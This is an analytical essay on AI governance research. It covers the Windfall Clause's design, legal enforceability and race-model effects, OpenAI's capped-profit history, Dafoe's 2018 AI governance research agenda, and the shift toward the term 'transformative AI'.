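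O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. A payment of that size would have been absurd for the head of a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

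*The Windfall Clause* also argues that a shareholder would normally have only about three years after signing to bring a case, and that a court would be reluctant to cancel a distributor's contractual rights. It acknowledges that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. The comparison with stock options works best for firms that sign early, because directors who gave up an expected $207 billion could hardly defend it as a cheap way to win goodwill.

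### Who would receive the money

The FHI report does not settle who should get the money or who should hand it out. O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor to spend effectively, answer to someone for its decisions, be acceptable to the public and suit the firms, and they accept that these aims can conflict. They sketch three possible distributors:

- The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts who give grants to highly cost-effective projects. Its managers would live in different countries and couldn't approve grants that mainly benefited their own.
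- The Windfall Trust would have every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. It could pay out money or invest it for later generations.
- The AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI for widely agreed aims, such as the United Nations' development goals.

The first two show the conflict most clearly. Equal payments from the Trust are easy to understand, and people might accept them as fair, but $64 a year would change little for most recipients. The same $488 billion would give the poorest tenth of the 7.6 billion people $642 each. Health programmes such as malaria prevention might do even more good per dollar, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. But the best opportunities are mostly in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere who had lost their jobs to AI might object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing each country a minimum,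 which would make the fund less effective but easier to defend.

None of these designs gives the public any control over the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues say they largely leave aside who should control advanced AI and deal only with who should benefit from it. Their proposal therefore doesn't meet Erman and Furendal's demand that the people affected by AI choose its goals together.

### Could anyone enforce the promise?

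A firm with a windfall would have an incentive of hundreds of billions of dollars to break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would treat the clause as binding, either as an ordinary contract, if the distributor does something in return, or as a pledge to charity. A law student examined the clause under English law and shelved the project in 2023. The student's post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, argues that a binding promise may not be enough, because what matters to a firm is what a court would do if it broke the contract.

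English courts usually award damages for losses that were reasonably likely when the parties signed, and ignore losses that are only "remote speculation". If a firm broke the contract shortly before its breakthrough, the distributor would have to convince a judge that the firm was about to earn more than 1 percent of gross world product. A sceptical judge might award very little. A firm might then break the contract because it was cheaper than keeping it, which lawyers call efficient breach. If it owed $488 billion but had only a 60 percent chance of having to pay in full, breaking the contract would save it $195 billion on average, before legal fees.

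This problem complicates the legal case for the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues say directors can legally sign because a windfall is so unlikely, but the firm could later cite the same unlikelihood to argue that the distributor had lost nothing of value.

A court can sometimes order a firm to keep its promise instead of paying damages, but English courts won't do this if the distributor gave nothing in return, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party. The post therefore recommends that the distributor give something in return and that firms promise a special class of shares, since courts are more willing to order the transfer of something unique. It also suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, though the firm would want sceptics on the panel. The author found no complete solution and considered only English law, so a contract under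 another country's law might work better.

A firm could also try to avoid the payment without openly breaking the contract, by moving the profits to a subsidiary or relocating its headquarters, as American companies have done to avoid tax. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause could bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. Paying the money out to shareholders first would be illegal, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts.

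It is harder to prevent a firm from selling its AI to one that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues say the seller would gain nothing, because the clause would apply to the sale price as profit. This holds for a finished system sold at its full value, but a firm with a 1 percent chance of building AI worth $5 trillion might sell the project early for $50 billion. That is less than 0.1 percent of 2017 world output, so the firm would owe nothing, and a court would be unlikely to undo a sale to an honest buyer. The contract would also need to restrict the sale of unfinished technology, which would make signing more burdensome.

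The clause would be weakest against a firm with a decisive strategic advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a signatory might be powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing a court with wide reach and giving distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. These measures could help against a very rich firm, but not against one that no government could resist.

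### Taxation and other ways to share the profits

The simplest objection is that governments should tax the windfall instead. Elected governments have a better claim to decide how to spend it, and they can make every firm pay, including those that would never sign the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and present the clause as an addition to taxation. They argue that a voluntary promise needs only a few firms to agree, while a new tax needs a political majority and might face lobbying by the richest company in history. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach, given the concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

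The better argument in *The Windfall Clause* for a clause over a tax is that an American tax on an American company would mostly benefit Americans, while a clause could benefit everyone. The paper suggests that a well-designed global tax could replace a firm's obligations under the clause, so that the firm isn't charged twice, although an independent body would have to decide which taxes qualified.

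A tax on every firm in a country would avoid one problem with the clause, at least within that country. If only some firms sign, investors may prefer to put their money in those that haven't. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying distributors in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits, but they concede that a clause with bad incentives might not be worth pursuing.

"The Windfall Clause" gives less weight to two other alternatives, competition law and a public fund. American competition law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a company wins fairly, so it might not apply to the firm that built the best AI. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and give everyone dividends and votes, which would share control as well as money. But large stakes would be very expensive, and boards often block anyone who tries to buy more than 10 or 15 percent of their company.

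### Would a clause make a race safer?

Bostrom had already suggested that a firm commitment to share the benefits of AI could make a race less intense. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this by adding a windfall clause to the 2013 race model, in which teams can give up safety for speed.

The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. The new variable d, from 0 to 1, measures how much firms dislike the donation. At 0 they value the donated money as much as their own profit, and at 1 they think it no better than a disaster. If the winner's AI is safe, the payoffs are:

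- winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)
- loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

Here e is enmity, or how much a firm minds a rival's success, and τ is the share of the prize a firm promises to donate. The donation is worth the same to both firms, so the difference between winning and losing is (1 − τ)e. Promising half the prize halves what a firm gains by winning, and a firm that promises the whole prize has no reason to cut safety.

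Without a clause, two firms with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 (the highest possible capability) that learn each other's capabilities during the race face a 23 percent risk of disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 0.58. If both promise to donate everything, the risk falls to zero and each firm's expected payoff is 1 − d, so they gain by signing if d is below 0.42. This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms and e = 1, each firm's expected payoff without a clause is only 0.07, so they would sign even if they thought the donation 93 percent as bad as a disaster.

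A clause can also help after firms know their positions. In the earlier example of a close race, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If d is 0.4, a promise of 87 percent of the prize is enough to make complete safety the leader's best choice. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65, and its rival's from 0 to 0.52.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave an early clause during the race. Their formulas don't support this for a leader with a comfortable lead. In the first example, suppose d is 0.4 and both firms have promised everything. The leader can expect 0.6 if it keeps the promise. Without the clause, it would do better whenever its lead was greater than 0.3, which happens 72 percent of the time. It would still have been right to sign beforehand, because it might have lost. But once it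 knows it is ahead, it may stay in the clause only if a court can force it to, so the clause's effect on safety depends on solving the remedies problem.

The result also depends on every competitor signing. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if they all do, which would let any one firm block it.

Control over the donations also matters for safety. In a 2023 post in the EA Forum's *Windfall clause* collection, Larks warned that a clause could make a race worse if it benefited the chief executive. An executive who could direct the donations to favourite causes might want to win even more than one whose shareholders took the profits. In the model's terms, the donation would be worth much more to the winner than to the loser, so it would no longer align their interests. All three FHI designs reduce this danger by sending the money to an outside distributor, but O'Keefe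 and colleagues also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign.

### Extreme profit without an intelligence explosion

The windfall clause depends only on a firm earning profits that are an extremely large share of the world economy, so unlike the policy desiderata, it does not assume superintelligence. AI that improved steadily for forty years could produce such a firm if one company gradually took over many industries. O'Keefe and colleagues give ordinary economic reasons why this might happen, such as the low cost of serving another customer and the advantage of using the same data for many tasks.

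An intelligence explosion might never trigger the clause. If competition between several laboratories pushed prices down, customers would receive most of the benefit and no firm would earn a windfall.

The clause would raise little money from even large profits if several firms shared them. One firm that earned 5 percent of gross world product would owe about 0.8 percent of it. Five firms that each earned 1 percent would together owe 0.045 percent, one-eighteenth as much, although their combined profits were the same. Workers who lost their jobs would be no better off in the second case. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause covers only a narrow set of unlikely futures and that other policies would have to deal with the rest.

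### OpenAI's profit cap and later proposals

OpenAI came closest to putting the idea into practice. In 2019 it changed from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company, in which first-round investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in. Any returns above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap depended on each investor's return, not on the company's share of the world economy, so it could take effect long before the clause would. O'Keefe and colleagues cited it as a precedent and a possible model for other firms.

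The cap lasted about six years, until OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. The Foundation therefore benefits even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But it would have received all returns above the old cap, and its initial stake entitles it to only about 26 percent of them.

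This history supports the concern about enforcement. OpenAI's promise was part of its own structure, and the company renegotiated it as it grew and needed more capital. A clause agreed with an outside distributor would be harder to change because the distributor would have to consent.

A non-profit organization has since taken the name Windfall Trust and works on policies for sharing the gains from AI, a broader task than the one in FHI's sketch. AI companies have also discussed measures that governments would impose. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of ideas for further research that included taxes on the use of AI and, if the economic disruption was severe, national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Norway's wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, already held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. But a national fund benefits its own citizens, so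 the girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing from an American one.

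## The 2018 research agenda

*AI Governance: A Research Agenda* sets out the many questions Dafoe thought a new academic field should try to answer, including the one the windfall clause addresses. Version 1.0, from August 2018, is 53 pages long and answers few of them. Dafoe argues in it that advanced AI might arrive within a decade or two, that much of the harm it could do would fall on people who had no part in building it, and that good institutions were probably the only reliable way to prevent that harm. He adds that hardly anyone was working out what those institutions should be.

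### A laboratory with little time

Dafoe asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI laboratory sees a breakthrough coming and expects that a big push would bring superhuman ability in "strategic domains" within 6 to 24 months. These might include lie detection, hacking, the analysis of satellite images, persuasion, science and perhaps AI research itself. The laboratory doesn't know which ability will come first, how hard it will be to make the system safe, or how to use the system to benefit the world. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for everything else at stake with advanced AI.

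The scenario doesn't require an intelligence explosion. A laboratory whose system was superhuman only at persuasion would already have to decide who could use it.

To show that this could happen soon, he cites a survey in which the median AI researcher estimated the chances at about 10 percent within a decade and 25 percent within two. He presents these as the chances of AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power, but a footnote shows that they are for machines better than all humans at all tasks. That is a much higher standard, so the chances of transformative AI should be at least as high. He also warns that AI researchers are not expert forecasters.

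He describes four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove.
- Great powers could go to war, because AI made a first strike tempting, shifted the balance of power or sped up a crisis until nobody could manage it.
- Developers could build broadly superhuman AI that doesn't share human values, and people could die out or permanently lose much of what they value.
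- Competition could gradually force everyone to give up what they care about in order to keep up. For example, a country that protected privacy might fall behind one that didn't.

Only the danger from AI with the wrong values requires machines that are broadly superhuman. All four are what economists call externalities, meaning effects on people outside a decision. Dafoe explained why this matters for policy in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from the month the agenda came out. If the harm from some use of AI stays local, towns can try different rules and copy whatever works best, but if it crosses borders, countries have to agree on one policy and can't learn from local experiments.

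### Which abilities would come first

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters of questions, which he compares to the work of building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the constraints on construction, such as the price and strength of steel; AI politics corresponds to the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses; and ideal governance corresponds to the master plan they might agree on. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the announcement of a talk he gave at Stanford University that January, called the last cluster "AI governance", the same name as the whole field.

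Dafoe begins the technical cluster by asking whether progress will be both rapid and broad. An intelligence explosion is only one way he thinks this could happen. Many tasks might depend on a common ability, such as learning from very few examples, and a machine with it could soon do them all. Investment might also rise sharply.

A missing input could have the same effect. Suppose progress equals the smallest of three inputs, or min(X, Y, Z). If Y and Z have long been 1 but X is 0, there is no progress. When someone raises X to 1, progress jumps from 0 to 1. The inputs that were already available are an "overhang". For example, the world might have plenty of computers but lack the right algorithm, or have a huge number of digitized textbooks but no machine that could understand them.

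Another possible cause is that training an AI costs much more than running it. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that the computers used to train the first AGI might then be able to run 10 million copies of it.

If progress is gradual instead, some abilities will arrive long before others, and their order could matter a great deal. An AI that could disable an enemy's computers in one attack might tempt a government to start a war, so it would be better to first have an AI whose wise strategic advice might help the government avoid one. Dafoe suggests sorting future abilities by whether they favour attack or defence, whether they make it easy to destroy things, and whether they reward whoever acts first. Some abilities might help countries cooperate, for example by letting inspectors check compliance with a treaty without seeing military secrets.

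He is also cautious about planning around AGI. The concept is most useful if general reasoning brings many abilities with it, and if the resulting system transforms the world and arrives early. He finds it plausible that AI for surveillance, hacking or even invention will come much sooner than AGI. In that case, a government waiting for AGI could miss the most important changes.

### Forecasts that someone could check

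Experts often make predictions about AI without recording them precisely or counting their mistakes. Dafoe wanted forecasters to build explicit models and test them. He gave Wiblin and Harris the example of Frostbite, an old Atari game. AI systems played it very badly from 2013 until the middle of 2015, then passed human level within about a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend might have expected them to reach human level between 2050 and 2100.

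Trends can also mislead forecasters when they depend on rising spending. Dafoe cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had been doubling every 3.5 months, or increasing almost elevenfold each year. Over a similar period, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled only every three to five years, or grew by 15 to 26 percent a year. The growth in training compute must therefore have come mostly from developers using more chips for longer. A forecaster who extended the trend for a decade would have to explain who would fund the additional computing.

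According to an appendix to the agenda, a good forecasting target should be relevant to something important, reasonably likely to happen soon, and clear enough that nobody argues later about whether it happened. People who forecast it well should also be good at long-range forecasts, a property Dafoe calls "epistemically temporally fractal". A set of targets should cover different routes to advanced AI, because ten targets that all depend on the same breakthrough provide little more information than one.

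The target should also be an accurate sign that an important event has happened or is near. If E is that event and Y is reaching the target, Dafoe wants both P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) to be close to 1. This is demanding when the event is rare. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it is near, and the target gives the right signal 95 percent of the time in either case. In 1,000 such cases, the target would give an average of 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

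Forecasters learn most from events with a probability of about 50 percent. In information theory, finding out whether such an event happens provides one bit, compared with an average of 0.08 bits for an event with a probability of 1 percent. Dafoe makes an exception for an unlikely event that a few people take seriously, since everyone else would learn a lot if it happened.

### The cost of safety

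Dafoe uses the term "safety production function" for the relation between what developers put into safety and how safe their AI becomes. The inputs include money, talent, computing power and time for testing, as well as limits on what the system can do and a workplace where people report risks. Nobody knows the function's shape, but he thinks much of the governance problem depends on it.

Whether a developer can afford a safety method also depends on how the market rewards performance. If a precaution makes an AI product 5 percent worse and customers pay in proportion to quality, the developer loses about 5 percent of its income. But if customers all buy whichever product is best, it could lose all of its income.

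Dafoe defines easy, medium and hard cases by how much money or time safety takes, as a share of what it takes to build the system. He adds that perhaps nobody knows which case applies. The table uses a system that takes two years to build.

| Case | Cost of safety | Extra time | What governance would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 10% | 1 to 10 weeks | Set ordinary safety standards and catch careless developers |
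| Medium | 10 to 100% | 10 weeks to 2 years | Correct bad incentives and protect time for testing |
| Hard or nearly impossible | More than 100%, perhaps far more | More than 2 years | Stop every project from going ahead until safety has caught up |

He concludes only in general terms that a modest trade-off between safety and performance would make radical new institutions unnecessary, while a steep one might require extreme measures. This conclusion seems to follow from the figures. In the easy case, a laboratory with a six-month lead could take every precaution and still finish first. In the medium case, it could do so only if safety cost less than a quarter as much as development. In the hard case, almost no lead would be long enough, so rivals would have to agree to wait or be forced to.

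The medium case has four versions, which would require very different policies even if the engineering were the same. In one, companies already have good reasons to be careful, as bridge builders do. In another, they lack these reasons today but acquire them after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation, which could work only if the early accidents were small enough to recover from. In a third, people muddle through with imperfect incentives, as they have with nuclear weapons.

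In the worst case, developers take too little care because they want profit and power and are overconfident. Making the system safe might be manageable if they had two years to work on it after it was finished, but almost impossible if they had to release it immediately. Governments would then need a way to enforce a pause near the end of development, when the pressure to go ahead would be strongest.

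Regulators would also have to know whether a system was safe. Dafoe asks whether developers could separate a machine's goals from its abilities, so that inspectors could examine the goals without learning their technical secrets. If outsiders couldn't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, protection for whistleblowers would matter much more.

The safety production function doesn't cover all the risks in the agenda. Dafoe distinguishes accidents involving a particular system from systemic risks, which arise when many people, states and machines compete and cooperate. For example, AI could make nuclear war more likely without any system malfunctioning, by changing the military balance faster than countries could adjust. Three of his four sources of catastrophe would therefore remain even in the easy case.

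### Power and wealth

In the cluster on politics, Dafoe first considers what AI might do to governments. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons would remove that need. Other uses of AI could help citizens. Encryption might let the police search data for signs of a crime without being able to read the rest. Software could also help voters coordinate. For example, an American might promise to support a third-party candidate if 40 percent of other voters did the same.

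Dafoe also wanted researchers to study public opinion, because it can override the judgment of experts. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik, and Eisenhower's government tried to persuade people that the satellite wasn't very important. Within months, the public reaction had helped bring about the military research agency now known as DARPA. Emery-Xu and colleagues used Sputnik to illustrate what happens when a state learns that its rival is close behind, but in Dafoe's account the state already knew, and public pressure led it to act.

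Dafoe expected AI to concentrate wealth. As he told the Future of Life Institute, it costs Netflix almost nothing to show a film to one more customer. In such a market, the company that builds the best service may take most of the world's customers. Europe had no AI giant of its own in 2018 and might have found it very hard to create one. Governments in that position may subsidize a national champion, a policy Dafoe's agenda calls AI nationalism. Countries might also compete to attract AI companies by cutting taxes until they couldn't afford to support people who had lost their jobs.

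### Races and ways out of them

Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains, which tempt racers to give up safety, openness and democratic control. He writes that if close races are more dangerous, it would arguably be better for leading developers to keep their methods secret. But he leaves open whether close races are more dangerous, and a footnote cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

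The agenda is more specific about how countries might avoid a race. Dafoe suggests that they are more likely to cooperate on AI if:

1. both sides see a great deal to gain from an agreement, or to lose without one
2. they otherwise trust each other
3. they agree on what compliance means
4. each can quickly check whether the other is complying
5. being cheated wouldn't be disastrous
6. neither has much to gain by cheating.

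He thought AI looked worse than other technologies on the last four conditions, although technical tools might improve the fourth and fifth. He was more hopeful about the first, if countries came to see uncontrolled racing as a threat to human existence. He saw reason for optimism about trust because China and the West had a fairly cooperative relationship compared with rivals in earlier arms races. Yet elsewhere in the agenda he discussed the American trade war with China and the fears about technology that arguably caused it.

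Dafoe describes four possible international institutions, each stronger than the last. A safety agency would set standards to make clear what counted as compliance. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would also inspect projects and authorize states to punish violations. The third institution could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would develop AI on behalf of the world and have a monopoly on its most dangerous forms.

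The model for this last institution was the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed in 1946 to take control of dangerous nuclear materials. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe explained why AI would be harder to control this way. Some stages of nuclear production are dangerous in themselves, and a country has little reason to carry them out unless it wants a bomb. An AI system built for one purpose can often serve another, so an agency would struggle to restrict dangerous uses without restricting useful ones. AI is also worth far more to the economy than nuclear energy, so countries would have more reason to resist such control.

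Dafoe then asks whether a winning coalition could end the race, or whether one or more racers could "stabilize" the world alone without risking catastrophe. This resembles conditional stabilization in the policy paper. He says the cluster on ideal governance discusses what a "candidate world hegemon" should be like, but the word "hegemon" doesn't appear there. The cluster lists familiar protections against tyranny, such as elections, independent courts and the division of power. These work partly by slowing rulers down, and he doesn't explain how they would fit with a power that had to act quickly.

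### What people might build if they cooperated

Ideal governance concerns what countries should try to build if they can cooperate. Dafoe gives practical reasons for studying it before any agreement exists. Powerful governments are more likely to cooperate now if they can see a long-term plan that protects their interests. Companies and governments can also adopt good rules while little is at stake, including promises to share future wealth, as in the windfall clause.

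He identifies a conflict between two principles, security and autonomy. Protecting the world from dangerous AI might require central control of its development, or close surveillance of every project and the ability to shut any of them down. Either would limit the freedom of people and states. He leaves open whether several independent powers could provide this security together or whether power would have to be concentrated, and he asks which arrangement would restrict freedom least.

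For other principles, he refers to the policy desiderata that he wrote with Bostrom and Flynn. His list leaves out mind crime prevention and population policy, the two desiderata that concern digital minds. He introduces the list with "including", so he may not have meant to reject them, but a researcher who used the agenda as a guide to the field would not learn that these questions existed.

This cluster takes up only four of the 53 pages, and Dafoe calls it the least developed. This is a serious gap, because the agenda's argument depends on building the right institutions. The agenda covers why countries might fail to cooperate in much more detail than what they should create if they succeed. Dafoe recommends learning from political scientists and recruiting them instead of trying "to reinvent good governance". This is sensible, but few political scientists were working on AI at the time.

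### Questions that depend on other questions

Superintelligence was an assumption in the policy paper, but in the agenda Dafoe treats an intelligence explosion as one possible answer to an open question. He cites Bostrom among the writers who argue for rapid progress and Christiano among those who argue against it. He puts the question near the start because much other research depends on it. If AI gained most of its transformative abilities "at the same explosive moment", much of the work on the order in which they arrive would be unproductive. He attaches similar conditions to several other questions.

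| Question | More useful to study if | Less useful to study if |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities will AI gain first? | Progress is gradual and uneven | Most abilities arrive together |
| How will AI change democracy, jobs and public opinion? | AGI is more than about ten years away | AGI arrives within ten years |
| Will countries compete to cut taxes and welfare? | Other transformative AI is decades away | Other transformative AI comes soon |
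| How will countries compete for wealth from AI? | AI doesn't yet give a strategic military advantage | Security concerns dominate economic ones |
| Could personal AI advisers strengthen democracy? | Good advisers arrive well before AGI | An adviser has to be almost an AGI |
| What radical new institutions might be necessary? | Safety is costly and small advantages bring large rewards | Safety is cheap |
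| How could leaders keep their methods secret? | Close races are more dangerous | A larger lead doesn't make the race safer |

Only the first row directly concerns takeoff speed. The next two depend on when advanced AI arrives. If AGI arrived in 2060 and became superintelligent within weeks, domestic politics could still shape the four decades before then, but a detailed forecast of what came afterward would be nearly useless.

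Dafoe's rule makes sense mainly if domestic politics stops mattering much soon after AGI arrives, which is more likely in a fast takeoff. Suppose AGI had arrived in 2025 but needed twenty years to become superintelligent. Under the rule, domestic politics would be less relevant because AGI came within ten years of the agenda, even though voters and legislators would have had two more decades to influence the result.

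Researchers can't put off the work until they know whether progress will be sudden, because an intelligence explosion that settled the question would also leave no time for the research. Someone who thought sudden progress 80 percent likely might value a study of the order in which AI gains abilities at a fifth of what it would be worth if progress were certain to be gradual. The study could still be a good use of time if almost nobody else was doing one.

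### Priorities and objections

In the preface, Dafoe admits that the agenda focuses on extreme risks. He says this doesn't necessarily mean that they are likely, or more important than other risks. Extreme risks often need early attention and may get little from companies. He was also writing partly for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often prioritize extreme dangers. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for a machine-learning conference, Dafoe calls it a common misunderstanding that people who study technological risks must think them probable.

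This is a reasonable defence, but the agenda isn't neutral about probability. Dafoe writes in the first sentence of the introduction that AI is likely to become superhuman at most important tasks this century. The focus also affects which questions the agenda covers. It discusses inequality partly because inequality could weaken democracy and change which global institutions are possible, and gives much less attention to its effects on poor people today.

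Dafoe also refuses to say which work should come first. He tells researchers to look for questions that are important, neglected and possible to answer, but doesn't rank his own questions by these standards. His simplest advice is to begin with the questions that "most grab you". He told Wiblin and Harris that nobody yet understood the central problems well enough to choose one, so people should work on problems that suited their skills. For example, a historian could study past attempts to control nuclear weapons while an economist modelled races.

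There is a good case for a broad and diverse portfolio of research in a field with only a few researchers and no agreed methods. If everyone worked on the same problem and it turned out to be the wrong one, the field would have little to show for its first years. Dafoe was still arguing for such a portfolio in September 2020.

But his method could also leave important questions unstudied. In the same interview, he said that social scientists should look where they dropped their keys, not where the lamp shines. Researchers who choose topics that suit their existing skills may well study what is easiest for them instead of what matters most. He also had stronger views about priorities than the preface suggests. He told the Future of Life Institute that avoiding a reckless AI race was the most important issue to work on over the coming decades. Including that judgment and the reasons for it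 in the agenda would have helped readers decide what to study.

In its annual report, GovAI called Dafoe's agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field. A reader on the forum LessWrong agreed that the questions seemed fairly comprehensive but said most sections were just lists of them. The reader most liked the easy, medium and hard cases and the section on avoiding races, where Dafoe does more to explain how the problems fit together.

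Jessica Cussins, an AI policy specialist who appeared with Dafoe on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, raised an objection that applies to the agenda's structure. Asked how governments could keep up with a fast-moving technology, she replied that people and institutions were already making political and ethical decisions when they chose what to build, and Dafoe agreed. She added that governments influence these choices through the research they fund and the standards they set for the systems they buy. The order in which AI gains its abilities is therefore partly a political choice, unlike the price of steel in Dafoe's comparison, which the city's planners have to accept.

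## The move from superintelligence to transformative AI, 2018–2020

Dafoe's agenda focused on "transformative AI" instead of superintelligence. Between 2016 and 2020 his colleagues made a similar change in their papers and public statements. They began to treat superintelligence as one of several ways AI might do extreme good or harm, though they didn't argue that it had become less likely.

### Two versions of the same paper

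The change is easy to see in two versions of a paper by Bostrom and the same two colleagues. The 2016 abstract of *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* began with the claim that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". By 2018 the paper was titled *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, and its abstract began, "We consider the speculative prospect of superintelligent AI".

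The 2016 sentence makes a claim that a reader could dispute, whereas the 2018 one only introduces a topic. Bostrom and colleagues began the 2018 introduction with what they called a widely shared belief, that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, like electricity. They then turned to superintelligence, which they said people still viewed as more controversial. In the abstract, the phrase "the transition to a machine intelligence era" became "this hypothetical policy context".

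None of this proves that the authors had grown more doubtful about superintelligence. They were describing other people's views of it, and they still cited surveys in which AI researchers took it seriously. They had also already called it a "transformative development" in 2016. The 2018 version thanks several anonymous reviewers, who may have asked for more cautious language, but that is a guess.

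### How large the change has to be

The term "transformative AI" came from a funder. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it as Open Philanthropy's name for the kind of AI it cared about most. His short definition, the stricter standard in Dafoe's agenda, requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a longer one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

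- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that becomes the main cause of a transition on that scale.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main cause of such a transition.

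Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, AI that could do most of the world's jobs would meet the longer definition even if every government banned its use, but it wouldn't meet the shorter one without a transition.

He wanted a broader term than superintelligence or AGI for two reasons. AI with only a few superhuman abilities might bring different risks that still deserved attention. His forecast also depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which wouldn't require copying most of what a human brain does. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036) at 10 percent or more.

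Dafoe set a lower threshold for "transformative" AI in a footnote to his agenda. He observed that people used the word for anything from a new industrial revolution to the ordinary reorganization of an industry, and he chose a level in between, radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. This definition would let researchers take part in the wider discussion of AI, most of which wasn't about revolutions. It would also keep them alert to developments that start small, since the first steam engines wouldn't have looked revolutionary to most people. Penicillin, similarly, took about ten years to go from discovery to a convincing demonstration and serious funding.

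Dafoe also saw a cost. A broader concept, he warned, "may take our eyes off the most important impacts, diluting our efforts".

His own centre, the Center for the Governance of AI, soon defined transformative AI more strictly. The 2019 mission statement on its *About us* page describes transformative AI as systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". The statement doesn't mention superintelligence, and it includes more immediate subjects such as China's AI strategy.

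Other writers added their own definitions. The political scientist Michael Horowitz used the term in 2018 for AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used it for AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. The table applies each definition to superintelligence and to Dafoe's example of an AI that can only find nuclear submarines.

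| Source | What counts as transformative AI | AI that only finds submarines | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | A transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Only if it caused a change that large | Almost certainly |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Radical changes in welfare, wealth or power | Probably | Yes |
| Horowitz, 2018 | More than a narrow task, less than superintelligence | No | No |
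| GovAI, 2019 | Long-term effects that may match the industrial revolution | Probably not | Yes |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019 | AI replaces people in half or more of useful work | No | Yes, if people put it to work |

### Present systems with distant effects

The new term separated the power of an AI system from the size of its effects. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl of FHI and Whittlestone of Cambridge found that researchers often confused the two. Researchers had divided the field into "near-term" work, on problems such as biased algorithms, and "long-term" work, on problems such as superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought these labels mixed up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme.

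The answers can differ for the same problem. An algorithm already in use might increase inequality for generations, a problem that is near-term in its technology but long-term in its effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting such problems because they fitted neither label. They classed GovAI among the groups that study the long-term effects of AI at every level of capability, from present systems to very advanced ones. GovAI had thus kept its interest in the distant future while also studying present technology.

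The labels also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected to Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed.

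### Harm that nobody intends

Dafoe's agenda had briefly discussed systemic risks, which don't depend on any system malfunctioning. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) argued that analysts were paying too much attention to misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and to accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last person or machine in the chain of causes. The paper proposed also studying structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, or when existing pressures lead people to build or use it dangerously.

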